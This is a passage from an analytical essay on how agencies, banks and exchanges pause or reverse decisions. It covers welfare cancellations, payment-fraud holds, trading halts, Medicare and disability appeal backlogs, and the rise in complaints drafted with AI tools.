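The department restarted these cancellations on 26 October 2026, with corrected dates and new notices that explain what the person must do, by when, and how to request a review. It also began inviting people to claim compensation, though an invitation doesn't guarantee payment. In August 2026 the department's head, Duggan, promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that humans would be involved in key decisions before the remaining penalties return. DEWR's *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance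 Framework* gives early 2027 as the expected date for their return. The department consulted in September 2026 on a set of digital safeguards that Parliament had required it to adopt in 2022.

More officials will help if the software makes them answer both legal questions, but they will help less with suspensions, which providers can start. A campaigner quoted in The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) argues that extra staff at Services Australia will make no difference to the hundreds of thousands of people whose payments providers suspend each year. The advocacy group apcentre points out in *Employment secretary admits to questionable legality of Centrelink payment penalties* that pausing cancellations while allowing suspensions can leave people without money indefinitely. Anyone who pauses a faulty process therefore has to check what situation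 the pause leaves people in.

### Was procedure really the problem?

Robodebt arguably failed because the government chose an unlawful way to calculate debts, rather than because of its letters and deadlines. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the law. Short deadlines and poor letters would have harmed far fewer people if the calculations had been accurate. Because the government used averaging, even an excellent appeal system would have had to correct hundreds of thousands of debts that should never have existed.

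The Dutch affair supports this view even more strongly. Parents could appeal to independent judges at several levels, and the highest court still endorsed the rule that was ruining them. Better notices could have saved some parents, but only changing the rule could have saved those who really had paid slightly too little.

The argument fits the other cases less well. The American rule on Medicaid renewals was sound, but the states' software violated it. Australia's Parliament had given jobseekers more protection, but the software did not apply it. Michigan could lawfully punish people who lied to obtain benefits, but its agency treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof that they had lied. The Royal Commission did not attribute Robodebt's harm only to its illegality. It called the removal of people from the process "a key factor in the harm it did", in a passage that the Ombudsman's first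 report quotes.

Procedure also affects how long a bad policy lasts. CMS secured a pause and reinstatements within weeks of its warning, while Robodebt ran for almost three years after the public outcry of late 2016. CMS had authority over the states and no budget savings to defend, whereas the Australian government was judging a scheme it had adopted to save money.

When the same error affects many people, the agency needs a way to suspend the whole class of decisions, and each person still needs a right to suspend her own. Landau and colleagues recommend that designers build in an "off-ramp", a practical way to stop using an automated system that people cannot properly contest. The off-ramp has to work when somebody uses it. In the Australian jobseeker system, the department's head decided to pause cancellations, but 45 people still lost their payments automatically afterwards.

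During such a pause, some people who are no longer eligible also keep receiving payments, so it should cover only the decisions that the suspected fault could have affected. CMS could define the affected group quite precisely, as the people whom a state had failed to check individually. For Robodebt, the pause would have covered every debt based on averaged income, and the agency could have kept recovering debts calculated from real payslips.

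## Evidence from payments and securities trading

Banks and stock exchanges delay and reverse transactions every day. They deal almost entirely in money, so the savings and costs of a delay are easier to count there than in a benefits office, where a mistake may leave someone without a home or medical treatment.

### How instant payment removed a safeguard

Cheques and older bank transfers took days to complete. Customers who realised they had paid a swindler could often stop the payment by phoning their bank the next day, although nobody had designed the delay to protect them. Instant payment systems removed this delay. Britain's Faster Payments System, which opened in 2008, usually moves money within seconds, and a thief can pass it through several more accounts before the victim suspects anything.

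When the victim sends the money himself, banks call the fraud an authorised push payment (APP) scam. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), points out in *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) that payment networks usually let customers dispute a payment to a merchant and get the money back, but that transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard. These transfers therefore became immediate without customers gaining a way to recover their money. People in India reported about 260,000 digital payment frauds in 2021 and 2.8 million in 2025, and reported losses rose from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion. Wider use of digital payments probably explains part of that increase.

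A hold restores some of the delay before a payment goes through. Suppose a retired teacher tries to move £8,000 to a "safe account" on the advice of a caller who claims to work for her bank. The bank's software flags the transfer. The bank keeps the £8,000 in her account, stops her from spending it, and tells her what it suspects, so she can cancel before the money leaves.

Unlike most people with a right to object, the teacher gave the order herself and doesn't yet know that anything is wrong. The delay helps only if she changes her mind or somebody else discovers the fraud in time. The RBI argues that fraudsters depend on urgency and constant pressure, so even a short wait can weaken their hold over a victim. But a fraudster who expects the delay can tell her that the bank's staff are in on the theft and coach her on how to answer their questions. A call from a bank employee who describes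 the exact trick will probably help her more than an hour's delay alone.

A hold is itself an adverse decision for a customer whose payment is genuine, and most held payments may be genuine. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and the software flags 80% of scams and 0.1% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, the bank would hold 80 scams and about 1,000 genuine payments, so about 93% of its holds would be mistakes.

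The holds can still be worthwhile. If half of the scam victims cancel and each saves £5,000, the average hold prevents a loss of £185. That justifies the policy unless a hold costs an honest customer more than £200. In the earlier net-benefit formula, a low daily cost of waiting offsets the small share of payments that should not go through. Most people can wait a day to repay a friend, but someone about to complete a house purchase may not be able to.

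### Holds in Britain, Singapore and India

Three countries have chosen quite different triggers for a hold, and India has proposed two.

| Rule | What starts the hold | Length | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, from October 2024 | The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Up to 72 more hours | The bank must pay or refuse |
| Singapore, from October 2025 | More than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within a day | 24 hours | The bank releases the payment |
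| India, April 2026 proposal | A transfer reaches ₹10,000 | One hour | The bank releases the payment |
| India, November 2026 draft | A transfer exceeds a limit the customer has set | Up to one hour | The bank rejects the payment |

In Britain, delaying a suspicious payment depends on the bank's judgement. A bank must normally complete a payment by the end of the first business day after the order. It can take until the end of the fourth if, by the end of the first, it establishes reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. Under the *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), issued by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, that suspicion needs an objective factual basis. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions but doesn't justify a delay by itself, because even people with regular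 habits sometimes make one.

The bank may use the extra time only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank. It must release the payment as soon as it establishes that it should, rather than hold it until the fourth day. It must also tell the payer by the end of the next business day that the payment is delayed and why, unless it suspects the payer of complicity or the law forbids telling them.

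The bank bears some of the cost of a mistaken hold. If the customer was paying her credit card bill, the bank has to cover the interest and late charges caused by the delay, but it owes her nothing for a missed investment gain. This liability gives banks some reason not to act on weak suspicions, though it would do little to compensate a family whose house purchase fell through.

During the FCA's consultation, some respondents asked what a bank should do if it still suspects fraud on the fourth day but has found no further evidence. The FCA replied that delaying a payment does not change the ordinary conditions for refusing it. Refusal may not protect the customer, since someone who trusts the fraudster can try again through another bank. The guidance therefore confirms that banks can use the delay to talk the customer out of paying by any route.

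In *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) announced a mechanical rule for personal accounts at seven large banks. Suppose a man with S$100,000 sends S$30,000 in the morning and tries to send S$25,000 in the afternoon. The second payment takes the total above half his starting balance, so the bank holds it for 24 hours or rejects it, and does the same with later digital payments from that account. Held payments go through automatically after 24 hours unless he cancels them. He can verify an urgent held payment at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. Standing instructions and bills from recognised organisations are exempt.

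Customers and thieves can both work out in advance when this rule will apply. Taking 49% of the balance does not trigger it, and someone with S$40,000 can lose everything without triggering it. ABS defends the S$50,000 minimum in its *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) by saying that a lower figure could produce too many false alerts. The banks run other checks on smaller accounts, but the most predictable protection goes to people with larger savings, who may be better able to survive a loss.

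Customers can't approve recipients in advance, which removes one easy way for scammers to avoid the hold. The banks may also hold a transfer to the customer's own account elsewhere, because they can't see who owns it. ABS reports that the banks' security measures prevented S$78 million in scam losses in the first seven months of 2025, but that figure doesn't reflect the 24-hour hold, which had not yet begun.

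India's proposal of April 2026 was the simplest. A transfer of ₹10,000 or more (a little over $100) by an individual or small firm would be delayed for an hour, and the payer could cancel it for any reason during that time. Payments to merchants would be exempt. The Reserve Bank of India chose ₹10,000 because transactions above that amount made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. Customers could exempt payees they trusted, or skip the delay for an urgent payment.

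The RBI acknowledged that banks would have to rebuild parts of their systems, that customers might not understand why only some payments were slow, and that the delay would conflict with the purpose of instant payment. It also noted that fraudsters could talk victims into using the exemption. Bankers accepted the one-hour delay but wanted the threshold raised to at least ₹25,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Bankers Oppose RBI's 1-Hour Lag On Online Transfers Over Rs 10,000*. One banker feared that the delay would slow the growth of UPI, India's most heavily used instant payment system.

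On 23 November 2026 the RBI published draft rules without the one-hour delay, as Panda (2026) reports in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) describes the delay as dropped. The RBI's stated aim, quoted in Mint's *RBI proposes greater customer control for fraud prevention* (2026), is to prevent fraud by giving customers "greater control" over digital payments. This aim explains the draft's new spending limits and its switch for blocking all outgoing payments, but not why the RBI dropped the delay. It may have done so because of the drawbacks listed in April, but this is a guess. The delay may return, because a central bank report of 30 November still listed delayed credit as an option, according to Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026).

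As a separate protection, the draft lets a customer name a trusted person to approve transfers above a limit she chooses. If that person doesn't approve a payment within an hour, the bank rejects it instead of releasing the money. A fraudster would then have to deceive two people. Changing the trusted person or leaving the scheme takes 24 hours, so the fraudster can't get her to switch it off during the call.

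But the scheme is voluntary, and people who don't expect to be fooled have little reason to join. The April proposal would have enrolled everyone aged 70 or over and people with disabilities, with a right to opt out. The November version also excludes UPI, which carried 86.7% of India's digital payments by number in the first half of 2026, but only about a tenth by value. How much this exclusion limits the scheme's protection depends on how much fraud goes through UPI.

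### What the British evaluation measured

There is little direct evidence that any of these holds reduces fraud. In June 2026 the British Treasury was asked in Parliament how often banks had used their power to delay payments in 2025, and how much fraud this had interrupted. The Treasury minister, Blake (2026), replied in *Payments* that the Treasury does not collect this data. Asked separately how effective the power was, Blake offered no assessment. The FCA expects banks to record the reason, length and outcome of each delay, so banks should have the information needed to answer.

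The best study available, *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), concerns a related policy. The regulator responsible for that policy commissioned the study from Frontier Economics, a consultancy. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of domestic APP scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The rule does not cover customers who failed to take enough care, unless a vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

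The value of scams sent through Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the first year of the policy than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 40,000 a month to 35,000. Reimbursement rose from 54% of victims' losses to 65%, but payment firms fund these refunds, and little of the money may be recovered from the scammers. The RBI reports low recovery rates in India once a payment has gone through, which is a good reason to stop scam payments before they are sent.

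Frontier Economics gives two main reasons for crediting the policy. Payment firms said in interviews and surveys that the policy had led them to strengthen their controls. Fraud also fell most at the firms where it had been highest, which had the most room to improve. The second reason is weakened by the fact that firms with unusually high fraud in one year tend to have less in the next even if nothing changes. The policy also applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

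The study can't isolate the effect of the power to delay payments. That power began on 30 October 2024, about three weeks after mandatory reimbursement, so the figures combine any effects of the two. But the policies complement each other. A bank that must pay half of a customer's loss has a reason to hold a suspicious transfer. Without that liability, holding a transfer mainly brings the bank complaints about the delay.

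The policy cost firms an extra £44–56 million a year in fraud prevention, claims handling and compliance. Their total reimbursement bill did not change, because they repaid a larger share of a smaller loss. Subtracting the extra spending from the £73 million benefit leaves a net gain of £17–29 million.

Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. International scams, which the policy does not cover, rose by £39 million a year. Frontier Economics also estimates that scams not yet reported could add another £18 million to the benefits, since victims of investment fraud may take months or years to notice. If the policy caused the whole increase in international scams, the result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the policy. This is plausible, but the study does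 not estimate that growth and could not measure how much fraud had moved to payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

It also does not assign a monetary value to the inconvenience to honest customers. Stronger controls seem to have added friction in some cases, though there is limited evidence of serious wider harm. But if firms wrongly held a million payments a year and each hold cost the customer £10 in time and trouble, the £10 million total would exceed the largest gain in that last range.

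### When the bank bears the wait

In the United States, a bank that needs more time to investigate a disputed electronic transfer has to give the customer the money in the meantime. This rule comes from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it.

Suppose a woman finds a $600 withdrawal on her bank statement that she didn't make. She has 60 days from when the bank sent the statement to report it. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for some transactions such as debit-card purchases in shops, but only if it first returns the disputed sum to her account as provisional credit. It may withhold up to $50 of that credit if it reasonably believes the withdrawal was unauthorised.

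She can spend the credit while the bank investigates. If the bank finds that she made the withdrawal, it must explain this in writing and can take the $600 back. For the next five business days, it must still honour certain payments that the credit would have covered, such as her rent cheque, without charging her for an overdraft.

A slow investigation now costs the bank instead of the customer. At 5% interest, lending her $600 for 45 days costs the bank about $3.70, whereas going without the money could cost her much more. The bank's larger risk is that a dishonest customer will spend the credit and disappear. The bank can ask for written confirmation of a complaint made by phone, and doesn't have to give provisional credit if the confirmation doesn't arrive within ten business days. This discourages some false claims, but it can also leave people without credit because they thought one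 phone call was enough.

Under the Act, a court can award triple damages if a bank neither provided the credit on time nor investigated in good faith.

None of this would generally help the retired teacher, because the Act protects people against transfers they did not authorise, and she sent the £8,000 herself. If the caller had tricked her into revealing her password and then made the transfer, an American bank would usually have to treat it as unauthorised, so victims of the same lie can get opposite results depending on who made the transfer. Britain's reimbursement rule deals with this much better.

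### Trading pauses

Stock exchanges need to act faster than banks, because a faulty program can make thousands of trades while a person is reading the first alert. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor had begun an automated sale of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Buyers became scarce and the price of the contracts fell quickly.

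At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling. Some sold for a cent, while a few other shares sold for $100,000. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that five seconds was long enough for buyers to return.

The United States already had pauses for the whole market, but prices did not fall far enough that day to trigger them. Regulators later lowered the thresholds. If the S&P 500 drops 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading now stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a 20% drop ends trading for the day. (The first two pauses do not apply in the last 35 minutes.)

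Exchanges also added price limits for individual shares. Software blocks any trade more than 5% above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes for most large companies, and more than 10% for many smaller ones. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. For example, if a share with a 5% limit has averaged $100, a sale at $90 can't go through until the average has fallen or trading has paused and reopened.

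These rules delay a whole class of transactions without waiting for a complaint, and trading restarts on a schedule. A benefits agency could use a similar rule. If it normally ends 200 people's payments a week and its software suddenly selects 5,000, the system could automatically pause the terminations until someone has examined a sample.

Pauses can also make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall in its main share index, and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would stop investors from selling for the rest of the day, so they had a strong reason to sell quickly. The government suspended the system after four days. The American thresholds of 7% and 13% are further apart. The 7% pause took effect on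 four days in March 2020, and the market did not reach 13% before the 3:25 p.m. cutoff on any of them.

Pausing some shares while others continue to trade causes a different problem. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund's price depends on the shares it owns, so traders who could not see current prices for those shares could not tell what the fund was worth.

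### Cancelling clearly erroneous trades

If a pause comes too late, an exchange can cancel a trade whose price was obviously wrong. A trader normally has 30 minutes to request this. The exchange aims to decide within another 30 minutes, and must do so before trading opens the next day. The losing side then has 30 minutes to appeal.

These deadlines would be far too short for a benefit claimant. They suit traders because both sides use staff and software to monitor their transactions, and because a buyer may resell the shares within seconds. Each resale adds another person who relied on the first trade. Blockchain challenge windows can last a week partly because the disputed money stays where it is.

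After the flash crash, American exchanges adopted fixed thresholds for normal trading hours:

| Trades in question | Distance from the reference price |
|---|---|
| One share, priced up to $25 | 10% |
| One share, priced from $25 to $50 | 5% |
| One share, priced above $50 | 3% |
| An event affecting 5 to 20 shares | 10% |
| An event affecting more than 20 shares | 30% |

If a $40 stock mistakenly sells for $37, a 7.5% difference, the exchange can cancel the trade when the mistake affects only that stock. If the same mistake affects 30 different stocks, the price has to fall to $28. The higher threshold limits the number of innocent traders whose purchases are cancelled. Since 2022, exchanges have generally let trades inside the price bands stand during normal hours, so they now rely more on preventing bad trades than on cancelling them.

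The thresholds exist because exchanges had to improvise in 2010. After the flash crash, they decided to cancel trades whose prices were at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., which removed more than 20,000 trades. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who had sold one for $17 did not. Traders who bought during the crash could not know which of their purchases would stand. If a trader fears that an exchange will cancel her profitable purchases but not her resales of the same shares, she has good reason to stop buying when buyers are most needed.

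The strict new thresholds applied to Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, when its software failed on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that activated an obsolete program still on the eighth. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm did not treat such emails as alerts and nobody acted on them.

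The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight lost more than $460 million and soon needed a rescue by outside investors. The outcome was harsh but fair, because the people on the other side had traded in good faith and Knight was the only party that could have tested its software. The same reasoning counts against an agency that overpays someone because of its own programming error and later demands the money back. The recipient could not have checked the code and may have already spent the money on rent.

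On 3 June 2024, a fault in the market's own systems affected the price bands for about 40 stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, which had been worth about $627,000 each, appeared to trade at $185.10. The exchange paused trading. It later cancelled every trade in those shares at or below $603,718.30 between 9:50 and 9:51 a.m., and did not allow appeals.

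During the pause, some customers of the broker Interactive Brokers placed orders to buy at whatever price was available. When trading resumed, the price briefly rose above $740,000, and some of them paid close to that. The exchange refused to cancel these trades, and Interactive Brokers lost about $48 million after compensating its customers. The buyers had been responding to a false price and a pause, both caused by a fault in the market itself, though the exchange could argue that they had set no maximum price and that an 18% difference is much less obviously wrong than a 99.97% one. Orders pile up while nobody can trade, so trading must be restarted carefully after a pause.

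### What a day of waiting costs

A share trade also has a built-in wait, called the settlement period, between agreeing the trade and exchanging the shares for the money. If a broker goes bankrupt during that time, the other side may have to trade again at a worse price. In the United States, the National Securities Clearing Corporation guarantees most share trades against this risk. In return, brokers deposit collateral, which they can't use for anything else until they get it back.

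On 28 May 2024 the United States shortened settlement from two business days to one. The clearing corporation's main collateral fund soon averaged about $9.8 billion, down from $12.8 billion over the previous three months. If brokers could have earned 5% on the $3 billion difference, the extra day was costing them about $150 million a year.

The size of the fall is roughly what simple theory predicts. If each day's price movements are independent, the risk grows with the square root of the number of days:

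**Risk after one day ÷ risk after two days = √1/√2 ≈ 0.71**

Halving the wait should therefore reduce the risk by about 29%, and the fund fell by 23%. The match is only approximate, because the fund also covers other risks, and calmer markets would have reduced it too.

An average understates how burdensome waiting can be in a crisis. In January 2021, small investors rushed to buy shares in the video-game retailer GameStop, many of them through the broker Robinhood. Trades took two days to settle, and early on 28 January the clearing corporation told Robinhood to deposit about $3 billion more as security for unsettled trades. It later reduced the demand, and Robinhood paid about $700 million. Robinhood stopped its customers from buying GameStop and several other shares that day, so they bore part of the burden of the two-day wait.

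Eliminating the wait would create other problems. A broker that buys $100 million of a share during the day and sells $98 million of it only has to pay the $2 million difference at settlement. With instant settlement, it would need the money for each purchase as it happened. Staff also use the wait to find and correct mismatched records. The share of trades that failed to settle on time stayed at about 2% after the wait was shortened to one day, so one day seems to be enough for most of this work. However, firms had to start confirming more trades on the day they made them.

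The shorter wait also moved some costs to investors abroad. A fund manager in Tokyo who buys American shares needs dollars to pay for them, and her office is closed for much of the one day she now has to obtain the currency. She can hold dollars in advance or pay more to get them quickly. The $150 million saving does not account for these costs.

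## Overload, delay and gaming

Unlike a share trade, which settles on a fixed date, a challenge waits until a reviewer has time for it. Suppose people file 1,000 challenges a month with an office that can decide 800. The backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 2,400 after a year, so a person who files then waits three months for a reviewer to open the file. After two years the wait is six months, even though the reviewers are working as fast as before.

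Clearing a backlog takes more staff than keeping it from growing. If the office hires enough people to decide 1,000 challenges a month, the backlog stays at 2,400. To clear it within another year, the office has to decide 1,200 a month, 50% more than it decided at the start.

The wait also affects who files. Suppose an authority rightly withdraws a shopkeeper's licence but lets her stay open until it rules on her objection. The shop earns $1,500 a month, and objecting costs her $2,000 in legal fees. By filing a hopeless objection, she loses $500 if the authority rules within a month but gains $2,500 if it takes three. Once 150 people a month file just for the delay, the backlog grows by 350 a month instead of 200, and the longer wait leads still more people to do the same. Requiring people to repay benefits that continued during the wait weakens this incentive.

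If the decision takes effect at once, a long queue instead discourages people from contesting it. The agency keeps their money while they wait, and some with good cases give up.

### Medicare's four-year wait

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. When it refuses to pay for a treatment, the hospital or patient can appeal. Contractors decide the first two levels of appeal. The third goes to an administrative law judge, who generally has 90 days to decide.

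Appeals to the judges rose from 41,733 in fiscal year 2010 to 432,534 in 2014, according to GAO's *Medicare Fee-For-Service* (2016), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. The budget of the judges' office rose by only 16%. In 2014 the judges issued 96% of their decisions late. HHS, the federal health department, publishes the average time an appeal took:

| Fiscal year | Average days to a decision |
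|---|---|
| 2009 | 95 |
| 2012 | 135 |
| 2014 | 415 |
| 2016 | 877 |
| 2018 | 1,194 |
| 2020 | 1,430 |
| 2022 | 725 |
| 2023 | 137 |
| 2024 | 71 |

Much of the increase came from recovery auditors, contractors who check paid Medicare claims for improper payments. They often concluded that a hospital could have treated a patient without admitting her. GAO found that their denials led to 140 appeals to the judges over hospital and other inpatient care in 2010, and 216,271 in 2014.

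Filing was free, and the judges fully reversed 54% of the refusals they ruled on in 2014. HHS attributed the high reversal rate partly to new evidence and to judges' freedom to depart from its guidance. In a primer on the appeals process, it complained that some companies seemed to regard appealing every claim as good business practice. Five appellants filed more than 40% of the appeals in 2015. A company with a good chance of winning has an honest reason to appeal often, so this concentration suggests gaming but doesn't prove it. Neither HHS nor GAO reports how often the five largest appellants won, so it is hard to tell how many of their appeals were unfounded.

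Providers had little to gain from waiting for a judge. Medicare could collect a disputed overpayment after the second-level decision, but before the judge ruled. If the provider then won, Medicare returned the money with about 10% annual interest. CMS estimated that late rulings cost it an extra $17.8 million in interest between 2010 and 2015. While they waited, hospitals had trouble maintaining buildings and buying supplies, and some had reason to avoid patients whose treatment might lead to a long dispute.

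### How the backlog cleared

The American Hospital Association and three hospital organisations sued HHS in May 2014. In *American Hospital Association et al v. Sebelius*, Boasberg (2016) ordered HHS to cut the backlog in stages and eliminate it by the end of 2020. An appeals court, citing Kant's principle that "ought implies can", overturned the order because the judge had not established that HHS could lawfully comply.

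In March 2018 Congress provided $182.3 million, which HHS expected to more than double the number of appeals it could decide. In *American Hospital Association v. Azar* (2018), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then ordered HHS to meet its own forecast. HHS had to cut the backlog of 426,594 appeals by 19% by the end of fiscal year 2019, 49% by 2020 and 75% by 2021, and clear the rest by 2022. The American Hospital Association (2022) reported that HHS later told the court it would probably miss the last deadline. By 31 March 2023 only 663 late appeals remained.

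The number of pending Medicare appeals fell from more than 886,000 in 2015 to 417,198 by late 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare appeals backlog down more than 52% since 2015, HHS reports*. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS got rid of most of Medicare appeal backlog* names the extra funding as a major reason the backlog was mostly cleared. But HHS expected that funding to raise its capacity by only 23% in 2018, so something else must explain most of the fall up to then.

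CMS resolved about 258,000 cases through a settlement that offered hospitals part of the disputed money if they withdrew their appeals. That was more than three years' work for the judges at the time. New filings also fell, from 474,063 in 2014 to 240,360 in 2015 by HHS's count, probably partly because Congress and CMS had limited the recovery auditors. This was still three times what the judges could decide in a year, so they still needed more staff.

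The average wait peaked in 2020, after the backlog had shrunk by more than half, because HHS counts an appeal's waiting time only when the appeal is decided, and judges were then working through old cases. In 2015 the average was 662 days, but HHS estimated that the existing backlog would take 11 years to clear. Excluding settled appeals still on its books, it would take about nine. For someone deciding whether to appeal, the size of the backlog and the number of decisions a month are therefore a better guide than the average wait.

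### Waiting for disability benefits

The judges' office began putting patients' own appeals first in 2013, so hospitals and suppliers bore most of the Medicare delay. In disability cases, the delay falls on applicants who need the money. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020) examined about nine million appeals against refusals between fiscal years 2008 and 2019. Among people whose appeals had ended, 49% got benefits. For claims filed in 2015, the median time from the first application to the end of the appeal was 839 days.

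During those twelve years, 109,725 people died before receiving a final decision, about 1.2% of those who appealed. Between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 people filed for bankruptcy while they waited.

GAO did not establish that the wait caused either the deaths or the bankruptcies. Disability applicants are sicker than most people, and during the same six years about 45,000 went bankrupt before applying and another 90,000 after a final decision. But roughly 21,000 of those who went bankrupt during an appeal (44.6%) later won, and earlier payments might have kept some of them solvent. Relatives can pursue a dead applicant's claim for back pay, but the money comes too late to help the applicant.

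As first-time applicants, most of these people needed a faster decision or temporary payments, not a suspended refusal.

### Complaints written with AI

A chatbot can turn a vague grievance into a formal complaint within a minute and tell people where to send it. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264. Her office believes this was partly because AI tools had suggested the Ombudsman to people looking for help. Inquiries rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492, perhaps because many of the extra complaints concerned matters outside her remit or because the office lacked staff.

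Australia's financial complaints body received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, Capital Brief reports. A spokesperson said complaints written with AI sometimes cite law that does not apply in Australia, which slows cases down. But in *Cost-of-living crisis drives rise in ombudsman caseload*, the body's chief ombudsman also blamed household financial stress for the growing caseload, so AI may explain only part of the increase.

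The British evidence is also mixed. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen complaints bodies and found a recent surge at the main ones, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that AI caused it. Complaints have grown longer too. According to CCMA, a contact-centre industry body summarising a BBC investigation, one complaint about bin collection ran to 27 pages.

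Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service reviewed a small sample of replies to its initial assessments and found that up to 35% had probably been written or heavily shaped by AI. Some were helpful, but others cited laws or past decisions that AI had invented, and staff had to check them. The Service's *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* says this is not yet a major operational problem for the sector.

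Most people with grounds to object never do. If an office used to receive 1,000 challenges a month, half of them well-founded, and AI doubles the number, the increase may mean that more people are using a right they already had.

| | Before AI | More people with good cases file | More people with weak cases file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-founded challenges | 500 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Unfounded challenges | 500 | 800 | 1,400 |
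| Share that are well-founded | 50% | 60% | 30% |

Either increase overwhelms an office that can decide 800 challenges a month. But if most of the new challenges are well-founded, the office has discovered 700 more wrong decisions a month, and the agency should fix whatever is causing them. If most are unfounded, 100 more people with good cases have still come forward, although the challenges look worse overall because a smaller percentage are well-founded.

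The evidence is mixed on whether rising complaints are justified. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* reports that four British ombudsmen upheld between 71% and 86% of complaints at least in part in 2024–25, and concludes that the growing numbers of complaints concern real failings. However, ombudsmen generally calculate these rates from the cases they investigate, which leaves out complaints they reject at the start. *AI 'industrialising' complaints and poor service* (Simons, 2026) reports that complaints about health and income-protection insurance rose while the share upheld fell. Advisers blamed both AI and poor service from insurers.

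A badly written complaint can be right. Someone who cites a law that doesn't exist may still have a payslip proving that the agency got her wages wrong. If she could state on a short form which fact is wrong, a reviewer could find the payslip without reading a 27-page complaint.

### Charging for challenges

In April 2025 the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging professional representatives, such as claims companies, that bring more than ten complaints a year. Consumers still complain for free. The service reports that representatives brought about 4,300 cases between July and September 2025, down from 37,100 a year earlier. The share of cases they withdrew or abandoned fell from more than a third to 19%.

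The charge does not explain the whole fall. Regulators had paused complaints about commission on car loans, and these dropped from 14,400 to about 400 between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, according to The Independent's *Financial ombudsman sees steadier complaint levels after 'extraordinary demand'*. Complaints about irresponsible lending are better evidence, because the pause didn't cover them. The Financial Ombudsman Service reports that representatives brought 4,800 of these in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 13,200 a year earlier. Nobody has reported how many of the missing complaints would have succeeded.

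HHS once proposed a refundable fee for hospitals, suppliers and state agencies, but not for patients acting for themselves. An appellant who won completely would get it back. If the chance of winning is q, the disputed sum is G and the fee is F, filing is worthwhile when:

**q·G > (1 − q)·F**

A $100 fee deters a company with a 5% chance of winning $1,000, because its expected winnings are $50 and its expected loss on the fee is $95. The fee doesn't deter a company with a 54% chance of winning the same sum, but it does deter a person with a 54% chance of winning $50, who probably has a good case. About a tenth of second-level Medicare appeals concerned bills of $50 or less.

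Fees also favour people with cash, as bonds do on blockchains. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues that a fee high enough to affect a rich company would exclude many others. He proposes making identified people wait if they submit too much, instead of charging them. That might restrain a company filing thousands of appeals, but a benefit claimant can't wait. Charging only repeat commercial filers, as the British ombudsman does, is better.

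### Putting urgent cases first

An agency can sort cases by urgency without waiting for a request. HHS says the Medicare judges' office screens new appeals to find those from patients, and decides qualifying urgent disputes over prescription drugs within ten days. This favours people whose need is obvious from the type of case, and large companies wait longer.

A priority lane usually also depends on someone noticing or reporting a personal emergency. The US Social Security Administration marks disability appeals as critical if, for example, the person is terminally ill or can't afford food. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2022) found that appeals already marked when they reached the hearing office took a median of 201 days, those marked by staff there took 351, and unmarked appeals took 469.

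Many people who should have been given priority were not. Only 28.5% of cases the agency had labelled as homeless also had the flag for a faster hearing. Some offices demanded proof of hardship, such as an eviction notice, although the agency's policy did not require it. GAO warned that asking for too much proof could exclude people in real need, while asking for none could let others falsely claim an emergency. The agency chose to believe applicants unless it had evidence against them, and reminded staff that they could refer dishonest representatives for sanctions.

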